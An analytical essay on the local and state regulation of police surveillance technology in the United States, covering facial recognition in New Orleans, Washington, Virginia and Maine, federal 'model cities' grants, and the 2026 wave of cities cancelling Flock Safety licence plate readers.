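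Williams, the district attorney, defended the alerts by comparing Lagarde to a neighbour who looks out of her window and calls the police. That comparison fits an ordinary camera much better than a system that checks every passer-by against a list. Lagarde argues that the network is accountable to the people who host its cameras, since they can unplug them at any time. But people walking down Bourbon Street can't switch the cameras off, and most don't know that the cameras can recognise them. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told NPR that leaving surveillance to private citizens could let police get around constitutional limits on their own surveillance.

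Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts to her officers in April 2025 because she thought they might violate the city's ordinance. The Washington Post revealed the arrangement the following month. According to the ACLU of Louisiana, the 2022 rules allowed searches after a crime but not live facial recognition from an outside organisation. State police and federal agencies working in New Orleans continued to get alerts, and Project NOLA still sends the city's police what Lagarde calls "unsolicited" tips. He keeps track of whom the department is looking for, so officers don't have to ask.

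Lagarde had considerable private influence over the police, since he chose whom to track and officers acted on his alerts. His influence is harder to call capture of the city's government, because Project NOLA had no contract with the city, the council had never approved the alerts, and Lagarde says he was open about them from the start. Kirkpatrick wanted the city to build its own system, which would have made her department less dependent on him. The larger failure was probably that the council's rules covered requests to the state centre and nobody checked what else officers were using.

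### The bill to legalise live alerts

Two council members, Green and Oliver Thomas, proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would have made New Orleans the first American city with a formal programme of live facial recognition. Police could have used it to look for missing people and to investigate 49 types of crime, from murder to purse snatching. They could have contracted with Project NOLA or run their own system. The bill also included reporting requirements and barred using the data for immigration enforcement.

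Supporters could cite recent events. An attacker had killed people in the French Quarter on New Year's Day, and ten inmates had escaped from the city's jail in May. Kirkpatrick said facial recognition had helped identify one of the escapees on the day of the breakout.

Two state laws made it doubtful that the city could keep the bill's promise about immigration, though neither is about facial recognition. In 2024, Louisiana outlawed city policies that forbid cooperation with federal immigration agencies. Act 399, which took effect on August 1, 2025, makes it a felony for local officials to intentionally ignore or reject a formal request for cooperation from those agencies. If federal agents asked the police for face data, an officer who followed the ordinance might be committing a crime.

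A court-enforced 2012 agreement between the city and the federal government still kept New Orleans police out of most immigration work and took precedence over state law. But the city and Louisiana's attorney general were both asking the courts to end it. Rick Su, a law professor, told French that if the agreement ended, immigration agents could demand the data and refusing might be a felony. Green replied that he trusted the police and the oversight already in place. Morrell announced that he would vote no because of the conflict with Act 399.

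Thomas withdrew the ordinance after several postponements. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) quotes a spokesperson for his mayoral campaign, who said the ordinance needed more study and mentioned the new state law. Kirkpatrick's idea of a city-run system also stalled, partly because opponents feared that state or federal agencies would take control of it.

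The state thus stopped the city from expanding its own surveillance, but left the private network as the only live system. Lagarde presents this as an advantage because he says he would refuse to search for immigrants. The ACLU of Louisiana points out that immigration agents could subpoena his data. Its advocacy director, Sarah Whittington, told NPR in December 2025 that without a clearer ban on police use of the network, "we've defaulted to a private model". Eight months later, Current Affairs described the network as still private and adding cameras.

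In August 2026 the council applied its reporting idea to police drones, voting unanimously to require quarterly public reports, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). This time it asked for the figures while the department was still planning to expand the programme. That may be the clearest sign that New Orleans learned from its experience, although it learned about how to oversee the police rather than whether the technology works.

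### Who forced the corrections

Outsiders uncovered most of what the council learned about surveillance in New Orleans. Winston exposed the Palantir agreement, and The Lens got the police to admit they were using facial recognition. A lawyer from the public defenders' office, represented by the ACLU, sued for a map of the city's cameras. The city fought the lawsuit to the state supreme court and released their locations only in 2020, although the cameras were visible from the street. Eye on Surveillance drafted the first version of the ban, and its volunteers map cameras that the city does not control.

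This work takes more time and money than many towns can count on. The Lens spent a year obtaining and reading thousands of documents for one project, with help from a national fund for investigative journalism. Even with this scrutiny, the use of Palantir's software stayed hidden for six years and the use of facial recognition for at least two. A town that has lost its newspaper and has no organised activists could have similar arrangements and never learn about them.

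### Federal money with conditions

In June 2026 the Justice Department's *Making America Safe Again* (2026) announced nearly $300 million for two to four "model cities", which could spend it on AI systems, licence plate readers and surveillance centres as well as on staff, drug treatment and services for victims. To qualify, a city had to support the Trump administration's policies, including immigration enforcement, and invite federal agencies to take part in local policing, according to WJBO's *New Orleans Not Applying For Trump Model Cities Grant* (2026). Anderson (2026) reports in *The DOJ is doling out local police grants* that the department also tied $700 million in older police grants to cooperation with immigration officers.

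New Orleans had a $100 million gap in its 2027 budget, and officials were considering layoffs and the closure of a major homeless shelter (Bridges, 2026, *Layoffs, major homeless shelter closure on the table*). In July the city had withdrawn its request for a state commission to approve a private loan. *City Charts Path Forward After Withdrawing Bond Commission Request* (City of New Orleans, 2026) mentions warnings that some state leaders might take punitive action against the city's finances.

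On August 31, the day before the deadline, the city announced that it would not apply for the Trump Model Cities grant. Mayor Moreno had helped write both the 2020 ban and the 2022 safeguards. *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police* (Ludwig, 2026) describes weeks of campaigning by activists, and an organiser from Eye on Surveillance credits residents with pushing the city away from the grant. Verite News' *City of New Orleans will not apply for Trump Model Cities grant* also links the decision to concerns about federal oversight. Given her record, Moreno might have refused without the campaign, but her administration had seriously considered applying.

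Baton Rouge did apply. KRVS's *East Baton Rouge's $63M DOJ grant is a boon for the budget* (2026) reports that in November the Justice Department named East Baton Rouge Parish a model city and awarded it $63 million. Some residents worry about the role of immigration agents there too. Two governments in the same state have made opposite choices, so comparing their results could be useful.

The Justice Department says it wants results that other cities can copy. But it chose from cities that had agreed to its conditions, much as China's ministries often tried out policies in places where they were likely to succeed. The grant can also pay for extra officers, addiction treatment and AI in the same year, so even a large fall in crime in East Baton Rouge would not show which of them had caused it.

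## Facial recognition laws in Washington, Virginia and Maine

San Francisco and New Orleans each regulated facial recognition for one police department, but a state legislature can do so for every department in the state. Three states passed laws on facial recognition between March 2020 and July 2021. Washington let police use it if they first published a report and held public meetings. Virginia barred local police from using it, then let them resume a year later under a law that expired in July 2026. Maine, by far the smallest of the three with about 1.4 million people, banned it across government with a few narrow exceptions.

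### Washington and Microsoft

Governor Jay Inslee signed Washington's Senate Bill 6280 on March 31, 2020, and it took effect in July 2021. Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law* notes that its main sponsor, Joe Nguyen, was a Democratic state senator who also worked for Microsoft. Microsoft, which is based in Washington, openly supported the law, and its president, Brad Smith, called it "an early and important model".

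Under the Revised Code of Washington's *Facial Recognition* chapter, a police department that wants to use facial recognition software must notify its city or county council and write an accountability report. The report must give the product's rate of false matches and explain how the department will deal with error rates above 1 percent. The department must hold at least three community meetings, then publish the final report 90 days before it starts using the software. The council receives the report, but the law doesn't require the council to vote.

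In Washington, police need a warrant to identify people live or track someone's movements, except in an emergency. A court order is enough when they are looking for a missing person. They don't need a warrant to compare one photograph with a database, because the definition of "ongoing surveillance" excludes a single attempt to recognise somebody. That is the most common police use, so most searches don't require a warrant. *Governor signs facial recognition regulations into law* (2020), a statement from Washington Senate Democrats, said the law limited the technology to gathering evidence of serious crimes after a judge had authorised a search warrant, but the enacted text contains no such general limit.

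Vendors must let outsiders test their software for accuracy and for differences between groups such as races or age bands. If a test finds a material unfair difference, the vendor has 90 days to develop and carry out a plan to reduce it. Nguyen argued that problems found in Washington could then be fixed for all Americans. This version of the laboratory argument is stronger than the usual one, because other states would benefit from better software without studying Washington's results. But the law provides no money for the tests.

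The ACLU and the state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs both opposed the bill, for roughly opposite reasons. The ACLU of Washington's *ACLU-WA Statement on Insufficient Facial Recognition Regulations (SB 6280) Becoming Law* complained that it let the government use racially biased technology. The group also objected to Inslee's veto of a task force that would have studied the software's accuracy and potential for abuse. According to Inside Privacy's *Washington enacts new facial recognition law*, Inslee vetoed the task force because the budget did not fund it.

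Nguyen's job gave Microsoft an obvious way to influence the law, and the testing rule may have suited the company, because a firm that already sells online access to its software can open it to testers more cheaply than one that installs it on a police server. But the law restricted agencies that, by Nguyen's account, were already using the technology with few checks. Calling this capture would require showing that Washington would otherwise have passed a stronger law. The police chiefs' opposition also suggests that the law was more than a favour to the software's sellers and users. The law has no clause that stops cities from passing their own bans.

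Public evidence that anyone has enforced the law is hard to find. It sets no penalty, gives residents no specific right to sue, and assigns nobody to check whether local police comply. Each council posts its own department's report, while WaTech, the state's technology agency, handles reports from state agencies. Counting the departments that have complied would therefore mean searching every city and county website. As with New York's hiring law, a missing report wouldn't prove a violation.

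### Virginia's ban and its reversal

Virginia's first law grew out of a Virginian-Pilot investigation, which found that gang detectives in Norfolk had been using Clearview AI's app without city leaders' knowledge. Lashrecse Aird, a Democratic state delegate, drafted a bill in response. PW Perspective's *Virginia lawmakers ban police use of facial recognition* reports that police hardly resisted, that the level of support surprised even Aird, and that no lawmaker voted against the bill. However, BillSponsor's *Virginia House Bill 2031* records one House vote of 99 to 1.

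Aird's original bill would have let each city or county decide whether its police could use facial recognition. The final version instead required express permission from the state legislature. John Jones of the Virginia Sheriffs' Association told a local television station that the earlier "local option" had been acceptable because it allowed public input, according to Security Magazine's *Virginia's bill to ban facial recognition technology*. The change also stopped Virginia's cities from trying different rules. The ban took effect in July 2021 but did not cover the state police, as EPIC's *Virginia to Ban Local Police from Using Facial Recognition* (2021) pointed out.

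Eight months later the legislature voted to replace it. Scott Surovell, a Democratic senator, and Jay Leftwich, a Republican delegate, sponsored the new measure, Senate Bill 741. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), a favourable account from a trade association, reports that 31 Republicans and 23 Democrats supported it in the House, and 16 Democrats and 11 Republicans in the Senate. The Republican Speaker of the House voted no.

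Clearview had hired six lobbyists in Virginia, according to Virginia Mercury reporting cited in Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *SB 741 Support Letter* urged the governor to sign the bill and praised its accuracy standard and its requirement that the state approve vendors.

Supporters pointed to murders in Northern Virginia since the ban, including those by a serial killer, and said the software might have helped detectives find leads. They also noted that the state police could still use facial recognition without any special rules, and Leftwich asked his colleagues whether they wanted that use "with guardrails or not". This was a good reason to regulate the state police, but legislators could have done that while keeping the local ban.

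Christian Quinn, a retired police major who had led an analysis unit in the region, told a committee that police had used the technology in thousands of cases with "no misidentifications". This would be hard to know, because police wouldn't count a case in which they arrested the wrong person because of a bad match and never discovered the mistake.

Surovell argued that police line-ups have a 40 percent error rate and that facial recognition is much more accurate. But police often use the two together. The software picks out people who look like the offender, so a witness who then sees one of them in a line-up may be more likely to choose an innocent person. Laboratory tests of the software's accuracy don't measure that risk.

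The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) allowed 14 uses, including identifying a suspect on reasonable suspicion and identifying a dead body. It banned real-time tracking in public places and made misuse by an operator a crime. Police had to tell their local council 30 days before buying a system, unless the council had ordered the purchase.

Officers could not cite a match in an application for a search or arrest warrant. Supporters called this a strong safeguard because it forced police to find other evidence. But a judge might also approve an arrest without learning that the case began with a possible match from software, or that the match might have influenced the witnesses. Washington's rule is weaker in one respect because police can cite a match alongside other evidence, but they must tell the defendant about it before trial.

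### What 98 percent accuracy meant

Virginia's law required software that had scored at least 98 percent "true positives" in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. In a database search, this is the share of people the software finds when their photograph is in the database. It doesn't measure how the software performs when the person's photograph isn't there.

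Suppose police search for 100 unknown people, 60 of whom are in the database. Software with a 98 percent score puts the right person first in about 59 searches. If it always returns its closest candidates, it puts a stranger first in the other 41, even though it meets the standard. A stricter setting would remove some of those strangers but would usually miss more correct matches too.

Virginia's law required software to score 98 percent on "one or more" relevant sets of photographs, not across all demographic groups, as several summaries say. It separately called for "minimal performance variations" between groups but did not define "minimal." The state's purchasing office was somewhat stricter. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) required 98 percent on three sets in tests that search a database, or on five in tests that check whether two photographs show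 the same person. Software could therefore qualify without passing the database tests, though police usually need to search a database. Clearview's algorithm was on the approved list.

The ACLU of Virginia objected in *Oppose Expanding the Surveillance State* (2022) that NIST's methods don't reflect how police use the software. The Security Industry Association replied that NIST's tests include pictures of varying quality and databases of up to 12 million images. The tests are a fair way to compare products, but a department that searches with blurry stills will do worse than the advertised score.

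### Permission that almost nobody used

The 2022 law was, on paper, a well-designed experiment. Each department that used facial recognition had to publish how many searches it ran, the demographics of the people it searched for and how many cases closed because of a lead. A state agency would analyse the figures by November 2025, and the law would expire in July 2026 unless the legislature renewed it.

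The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no police department had reported any searches for 2023 or 2024. The state police had the software but also reported no use, and gave it up in March 2024. Because there were no figures to analyse, the report made no recommendations.

It surveyed the departments to find out why. Of the 154 that gave usable answers, 151 said they had not used the technology. Two of the others had withheld their figures because of continuing investigations, as the law allowed, and one hadn't known it had to report. Among the 132 that had never considered using the technology, 67 said they lacked the money and 57 said they had never thought about it. Departments cited difficulty meeting the state's policy and reporting requirements only eight times.

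This is hard to reconcile with the urgency of the 2022 debate. In Fairfax Connection's *Privacy Advocates Urge Veto*, Surovell said that Fairfax County used the technology more than 12,000 times before the ban, too often for the courts to handle a warrant for each search. Some of the difference may come from departments that did not answer the survey or did not report their searches. But if the reports are roughly right, the new law changed policing little, and most of the customers Clearview's lobbyists won permission to sell to weren't interested.

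The law expired on July 1, 2026. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a guide for prosecutors and police, notes the expiry and lists no replacement among that year's new laws. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* shows that the 2021 ban came back into force for campus police. The expired law had also suspended the ban for local police, so theirs should have returned too. The state police had no earlier rule, so Virginia is probably back where it was in 2021, with a ban for local departments and no special limits on the state police. That lack of limits had been one of the main arguments for changing the law.

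### Maine's compromise

Maine's law grew out of a ban in Portland, the state's largest city. The ACLU of Maine had worked there on an ordinance and ballot initiative that banned city employees from using facial recognition. Its article *Maine's Landmark Facial Recognition Law* describes how it then worked with Grayson Lookner, a Portland legislator, on a statewide bill. Lookner introduced the bill in April 2021 as an act "prohibiting" facial surveillance, but by June "prohibiting" had become "regulating" in the title.

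In between, Lookner and the ACLU of Maine had negotiated with the state police and the Department of Public Safety, which eventually supported the bill. Both chambers passed it unanimously, and it became law without the governor's signature. The negotiations had apparently settled any serious opposition, with the police gaining exceptions and the ACLU keeping a general ban.

The *Facial surveillance* section of the Maine Revised Statutes bars state and local bodies from using facial recognition, asking for a search or hiring a company to provide one, except for listed purposes. Police may request a search to identify a dead, missing or endangered person, or an unknown person in a picture when they have probable cause to believe that person committed a serious crime. Serious crimes include any crime punishable by a year or more in prison and some lesser offences.

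Local police in Maine can't run facial recognition searches themselves. They must ask the Bureau of Motor Vehicles, which has the state's driving licence photographs, or go through the state police to reach the FBI or another state's licensing agency. Vendors therefore can't get local police to use their software by winning over a chief or offering an officer a free trial. The bureau and the state police must log every request, and the public can see who asked, which crime they were investigating, and the race and sex of the person under investigation.

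Evidence from an illegal search is inadmissible, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue for a court order, though not for damages. The law may leave a gap, because it lets police use evidence from a facial recognition search "related to an investigation of a specific crime" without saying who must have run that search. A Maine detective can't ask a police force in another state for help, but could arguably accept a match that force sent unprompted.

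At the start of 2026 the law still stood exactly as the legislature had passed it in 2021.

| | Washington | Virginia, 2022–2026 | Maine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching with one photo | Allowed after a public report | Allowed for 14 purposes | Serious crimes with probable cause; dead, missing or endangered people |
| Live tracking | With a warrant or court order, or in an emergency | Banned | Banned |
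| Public information | Report, updated every two years | Yearly figures | Log of requests |
| Consequences of a violation | None stated | Criminal charge for the operator | Lawsuit; evidence excluded |

### Why the three states differed

Maine, the smallest of the three states, passed the strictest law, contrary to what critics of small governments would expect. Democrats controlled all three states when the first three laws passed, so party control doesn't explain the differences between them. Virginia reversed its ban after Republicans had won its House and governorship, but a Democrat wrote the new bill and Democrats cast most of the Senate votes for it.

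The presence of a resident technology company is a better explanation for Washington. Maine had no company like Microsoft, and a legislator working with the ACLU, rather than a company's employee, wrote the first draft of its bill. The first draft probably mattered, because it determined whether police had to argue for exceptions or civil liberties groups had to argue for limits. But ACLU branches were active in all three states, so their presence alone can't explain the results.

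Concern about crime was prominent in Virginia's reversal, as it was in New Orleans, though nobody showed that the ban had caused any crime. The effect of legislative staffing is harder to judge. Washington's legislature is part-time and many members have other jobs, which is how a Microsoft employee could also be a senator. Maine's legislature is also part-time, but it passed a very different law.

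Three states are too few to show which of these explanations is right, because there are as many plausible causes as laws and several of the causes occurred together.

### Fifteen states

A larger comparison would help, but the best available one describes the laws without testing what caused them. In *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, Laperruque (2025) counted 15 states that limited police use of facial recognition at the end of 2024. Laperruque works for the Center for Democracy & Technology, which favours such limits. Two of the 15, New Hampshire and Oregon, restricted the technology only when used with body cameras. Six had one stronger limit, and seven, including Washington, Virginia and Maine, had several. New Jersey's limit came from a court, which ruled in 2023 that police must tell defendants when they have used the technology.

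Virginia still belongs on the list even though its law expired, because the older ban is stricter for local police. Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* (2025) gives a higher figure of 23 states, but that figure refers to laws on how companies collect biometric data such as face scans.

The states on Laperruque's list differ politically. Montana and Utah, both conservative, were the first to require a warrant for police facial recognition searches. Laperruque thinks this rule puts little burden on police, because a picture of someone committing a crime already gives them probable cause. But police would still have to ask a court for the warrant, and Surovell's objection was about the courts' workload. Maine avoided this problem by requiring probable cause but no warrant.

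Some states show signs of correcting their mistakes. Vermont banned police use of facial recognition in 2020, then found that the ban also covered software for analysing seized evidence in child sexual exploitation cases. The legislature exempted that software the next year, the Security Industry Association reports. Minneapolis wrote a similar exception into its own ban in 2021, though the association doesn't say whether the city got the idea from Vermont. California, by contrast, let its ban on facial recognition with police body cameras expire in January 2023 and had not replaced it two years later.

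In November 2026, New Jersey legislators were considering new safeguards. *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026) reports that the sponsors want to find out how police use the technology before deciding what to restrict. Virginia tried to learn this after it had allowed police to use the technology, and it relied on departments to report their own searches. If the agencies that run New Jersey's searches kept a log like Maine's, the state could check the departments' answers against it.

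## Flock Safety's cameras: mass adoption and mass cancellation

Virginia's police hardly used the facial recognition software that their legislature had let them buy. Licence plate readers have been far more popular, and Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, has sold them all over the United States. Flock says more than 5,000 communities use its products (TechSpot, 2026). In 2026 cities began to drop Flock in large numbers, some only months after voting to keep it. More than 200 cities and counties have now turned against the same AI product, so the case is a good test of whether small governments learn from one another.

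### A cheap camera and a big network

Small police departments can afford Flock's cameras. New Bedford, a port city in Massachusetts, budgeted $36,450 for a year's subscription and support, according to The New Bedford Light. That is about $1,800 for each of the city's 20 cameras.

Police departments often don't pay for the Flock cameras they use. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) reports that Los Angeles police used 138 Flock cameras on poles and bought none of them from the department's own budget (ALPR stands for automated licence plate reader). A city council member's district funds paid for 39 cameras. The Los Angeles Police Foundation, a charity, bought 49 with donations from homeowners' associations. Flock lent the remaining 50 for free after the Palisades fire of January 2025. The loan was for six months,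 but the cameras were still there in July 2026.

Trials also help the cameras win approval. The council in Sanford, Maine, approved a 60-day test after police located a stolen car, according to *Sanford City Council reverses course on AI-enabled roadside cameras* (2025), a post on Ban the Cams, a site that campaigns against the cameras. One recovered car is very weak evidence for the cameras, though it can be persuasive at a council meeting. Sanford's council later unanimously reversed its decision, and one member said, "We're not ready for this technology."

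Flock's main attraction is probably its network. A department that joins can search records from other towns' cameras if those towns allow it, so a town that pays for 20 cameras may be able to search thousands. This helps detectives because stolen cars rarely stay in one town. Cities usually have an incentive to wait, but the network gives them more reason to join once their neighbours have. Flock could therefore spread quickly without anyone showing that the cameras reduce crime, so its number of customers is a poor measure of how well the product works.

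Sharing also creates more opportunities for misuse. If each agency independently had a 1 percent chance each year of improperly searching a town's records, the yearly risk would be 1 percent when only the town's own police had access. New Bedford shared its records with about 125 other agencies, which would raise the yearly chance of at least one improper search to about 72 percent. With thousands of agencies, misuse would be practically certain. Although a council can supervise its own police, it has no authority over police in another state.

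Towns did not always control who had access to their data. San José Spotlight reported that police in Mountain View, California, found that unauthorised agencies had searched the city's records for more than a year. The Fortune article *LAPD was one of Flock Safety's biggest government customers* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an audit in Oxnard, California, which found that Flock had enabled a "nationwide query" that let outside agencies search the city's data without the police department's knowledge, even though the department had set its system to prevent this. Illinois's secretary of state accused Flock of breaking state law by giving federal border officers access through a pilot programme. Flock has denied having contracts with immigration authorities and says its customers can decide which agencies to share with, subject to local and state law.

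### Counting the cancellations

Secure Justice, the group that sued San Francisco over its facial recognition searches, counted 214 cities and counties that dropped Flock between 2021 and late August 2026. Of those, 165 did so in 2026, compared with about 50 in the previous five years. Ninety left in August alone, roughly four times as many as in July.

214 is about 4 percent of 5,000 communities, but the two numbers count different things. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and decisions not to renew as well as cancelled contracts, so a city that pauses its cameras and later turns them back on could still be listed. It also covers sheriffs and other institutions. Flock has private customers too, so one "community" might contain a police department, a shopping centre and several homeowners' associations that all use its cameras.

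Flock says it is still growing. Its spokesperson Courtney Terlecki told reporters that new city partnerships had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026. If Flock counted the same 165 departures as Secure Justice, the ratio would mean about 1,650 new cities in eight months. But the company gave no totals, and "nonrenewals" may leave out contracts that cities ended early. Flock may well have been gaining customers overall while losing many that had looked closely at what it was doing.

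The count also predates several decisions that autumn. In September, WBUR's *Amid community pushback, law enforcement defends Flock cameras* (2026) reported that more than a dozen Massachusetts municipalities had switched off their cameras or ended their contracts. On December 3, the Providence, Rhode Island, city council voted to ban plate readers on city property, and the mayor promised a veto, according to Focal News' *Providence City Council Bans Flock Cameras* (2026).

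### Los Angeles and the ownership of data

In Los Angeles the dispute was mainly about the contract. Under a three-year agreement signed in 2023, Flock kept the rights to the recordings and could use them for any purpose. The separate agreement for the cameras lent after the fire made the police the sole owner of the data, but let Flock use anonymised records to improve its products. The city attorney's signature line on that agreement was blank.

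The civilian Police Commission asked in March 2026 how Flock stored and shared the data. A commissioner cited conversations with residents and officials as well as news reports about federal access (*LAPD's relationship with Flock Safety under scrutiny from oversight body*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). In May, council member Ysabel Jurado proposed that the city make no new agreements with Flock and plan to remove its cameras. Her motion (Los Angeles City Council, 2026) cited cancellations in Illinois, Texas, Washington and New York.

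In a July review, the inspector general recommended that the department suspend new cameras and contracts until the public had been heard, and that any future agreement, even one involving no money, require the commission's approval. In 2020, California's state auditor had recommended better data safeguards in the department's plate reader contracts, so the city had known about part of the problem for six years.

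The best-known finding concerns 161 vehicles that were flagged as stolen but turned out not to be. The inspector general's summary attributes these alerts to cameras in police cars. Flock supplied only cameras on poles, though *LAPD sidelines relationship with license-plate reader company Flock Safety*, by Smalley, blames the company for the errors, citing the news site 404 Media. Officers confirmed that the software had read the plates correctly and learned only afterwards that the cars were not stolen. The fault was probably in the list of stolen vehicles, which may have included cars that owners had already recovered. Another company's cameras would produce the same false alerts from the same list. It is unclear from the summary whether officers stopped all 161 cars, but an officer who believes a car is stolen may approach its driver with a gun drawn, as happened to Denise Green in San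 Francisco.

Los Angeles let the agreement lapse, and in July the department announced that it would stop using Flock until they settled who owned the data and who could see it. Within days it was negotiating a new deal, seeking to own everything the cameras collected and to bar Flock from sharing the data or using it to train AI. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* reported that the two sides still had no agreement in early September.

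Los Angeles continued to use plate readers, with 160 pole cameras from Motorola and readers from Axon (formerly Taser) in about 1,500 police cars. Denver also kept plate readers, replacing Flock with Axon. A city that changes vendors can get better terms, and Los Angeles's contract with Axon makes the police the sole owner of the data. But Axon's system could not search by plate number alone, so Los Angeles officers searched Axon's records through Flock's application. The inspector general found no written agreement about how Flock would protect those records. A new vendor also cannot prevent a police officer from looking someone up for personal reasons.

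### San Diego's reversal

About ten years ago, San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors, but public opposition ended the programme, according to a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted as PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). The city then adopted an ordinance requiring the council to review the police's surveillance tools every year. In 2023 the council approved Flock's plate readers.

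In November 2025, San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board told the city council in its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) that neither Flock nor the police were complying with the ordinance, and that the city should stop using plate readers until the police had corrected their annual report. Hundreds of people spoke at the council's meeting that December, most of them against the cameras. The council voted 5 to 3 to keep the plate readers, as KPBS reported in *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025).

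That same month the police signed a contract for another Flock product, Nova, without taking it through the city's oversight process. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed the contract in April. The police said Nova was exempt, in effect deciding for themselves what the city's surveillance ordinance covered.

A majority of the council voted again in June 2026 to continue the Flock contract. By October, support was weakening. Councilman Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly voted for the cameras, said that people feared immigration officers were using them. On November 12, KPBS reported that police had used the system to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. Councilman Raul Campillo withdrew his support the same day. Mayor Todd Gloria had said in October that limiting plate readers amounted to "making life easier for criminals", but he now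 promised not to veto a cancellation.

The council voted 7 to 0 on November 16 to end the programme, and Gloria pledged to switch off the cameras within 24 hours. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), reposted from KPBS, explains that the yearly review gave the council a regular chance to cancel. Council leaders only had to move the review forward from December. The decision also covered the city's newer streetlight cameras (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026, *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*).

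San Diego had the staff, expert board and ordinance that smaller towns lack, but the council took a year to act on the board's warning. A case of abuse that anyone could understand finally changed votes. The ordinance still mattered because it let the council act within days of the news.

### New Bedford's "annual subscription"

New Bedford's council reportedly approved money for Flock's cameras without knowing it. The police bought the cameras in late 2024 with a state grant. Flock's contract didn't need a council vote, because state law required one only for contracts longer than three years. The council had voted on the department's body cameras, which came with a five-year contract. When the grant ran out, the police put the cost of Flock's cameras in the 2027 budget under the name of a reseller, Insight Public Sector, with the description "annual subscription".

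Local reporters uncovered much of what happened next. The New Bedford Light obtained the system's search records and found that an officer had given "immigration" as the reason for a search in January 2026, although the department's policy forbade sharing data for immigration enforcement. The department's audits had missed the entry. Police said the officer was investigating shootings and had picked "Immigration (civil/administrative)" from a menu because it was the only option containing the word "administrative". If that is true, the records are poor evidence of why anyone searched, since an officer could just as easily hide an immigration search by choosing another reason.

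More than 100 people attended a public meeting on July 28, most of them apparently opposed to the cameras. In August a police review found that an officer had allegedly used the system to track her ex-girlfriend, and the department suspended it (GBH, 2026). The council unanimously asked the city to remove or cover the cameras, and in September it passed a temporary ordinance to keep them off. Councillor Shane Burgo wanted "tangible" regulation, not a permanent ban, according to *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown* (Lennon, 2026).

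Mayor Jon Mitchell vetoed the ban, although his administration had already told Flock that it would not renew the contract when it expired on November 12 (Bianchi, 2026, *New Bedford confirms it won't renew Flock license-plate reader contract*). He proposed his own rules for plate readers and thought they could become "the national model", but an ACLU lawyer disagreed (Bianchi, 2026, *Mitchell puts forth his own license plate reader ordinance*). On November 25 the council overrode the veto by 8 votes to 3, the minimum needed. Mitchell accused the council of throwing "the baby out with the bathwater" (Focal News, 2026, *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras*). The cameras had already been off for three months, so the vote mainly decided whether the police could replace them.

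### Cities that kept the cameras

San José's council voted unanimously in March 2026 to keep its plate readers but tighten the rules, as its police chief had proposed, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026). Nearby Mountain View had cancelled its contract two weeks earlier. The Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras* (2026) reported that the city's police chief had switched off the cameras himself but still said the pilot had "demonstrated clear value". Both cities seem to have considered the cameras useful but to have differed on whether better rules would be enough.

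A city may keep its cameras even when much of its council dislikes them. Cleveland's council extended its contract in July, but only for six months and with added privacy protections. The vote was 9 to 6, with most East Side members in favor and most West Side members opposed (WYSU's *Cleveland extends Flock contract 6 months, promises guardrails*, 2026). "We cannot have the license plate readers go dark," said Michael Polensek, who represents an East Side ward. Other agencies had searched Cleveland's cameras about 2,000 times in 2025 for immigration-related reasons, Cleveland Scene reported, but the police had cut off such searches that November. In Newburgh, New York, a vote to cancel failed in August after councillors argued over whether the resolution went far enough (WAMC's *Newburgh City Council can't get Flock ban over the line*, 2026).

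Police make strong claims for the technology. New Bedford's chief, Jason Thody, said that Flock was "involved in just about every investigation we do". He is more credible than most because he had just cancelled the city's contract for ShotSpotter, the gunshot detection system, because he thought it wasn't worth the money. But even if officers consult Flock's database in every case, it may not be the reason any of them is solved.

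Los Angeles has better figures, though they come from the cameras in police cars. In August and September 2025, alerts from those cameras led officers to 337 stolen vehicles, and 68 alerts led to 74 arrests. Officers also followed up roughly one alert about a car that wasn't stolen for every two stolen cars they recovered. The department's cameras of all types recorded 210 million plates in the same two months, so nearly all the drivers they recorded had nothing to do with these results. The inspector general found that officers kept incomplete records of what they did after an alert.

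These figures show that plate readers find stolen cars, but not how many of those cars the police would have found anyway or whether the cameras reduced theft. The cancellations could help to answer both questions. Ninety governments left Flock in one month while thousands kept it, so a researcher could compare the change in stolen-car recoveries after towns turned their cameras off with the change over the same period in similar towns that kept theirs. The towns that cancelled may differ in other ways, and some switched to another vendor, but few policies are reversed in so many places at nearly the same time.

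### What cities learned from one another

Some governments used findings and decisions from elsewhere. Los Angeles's inspector general cited University of Washington research on federal access to Flock's data, an internal audit from Mountain View, and decisions to drop the company in six other places, including Hillsborough, North Carolina, and Flagstaff, Arizona. Such citations are much better evidence of learning than the number of adoptions.

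Lessons of this kind also apply to other cities, because all of Flock's customers use much the same software. When Oxnard finds that outsiders could search its records despite its settings, every other customer has reason to check its own. One good audit can be enough to reveal such a problem, whereas the cameras' effect on car theft depends on the town and takes a lot of data to measure. Dayton, Ohio, checked its records and found more than 7,000 immigration-related searches by outside agencies. Officials then covered all 72 cameras with black rubbish bags.

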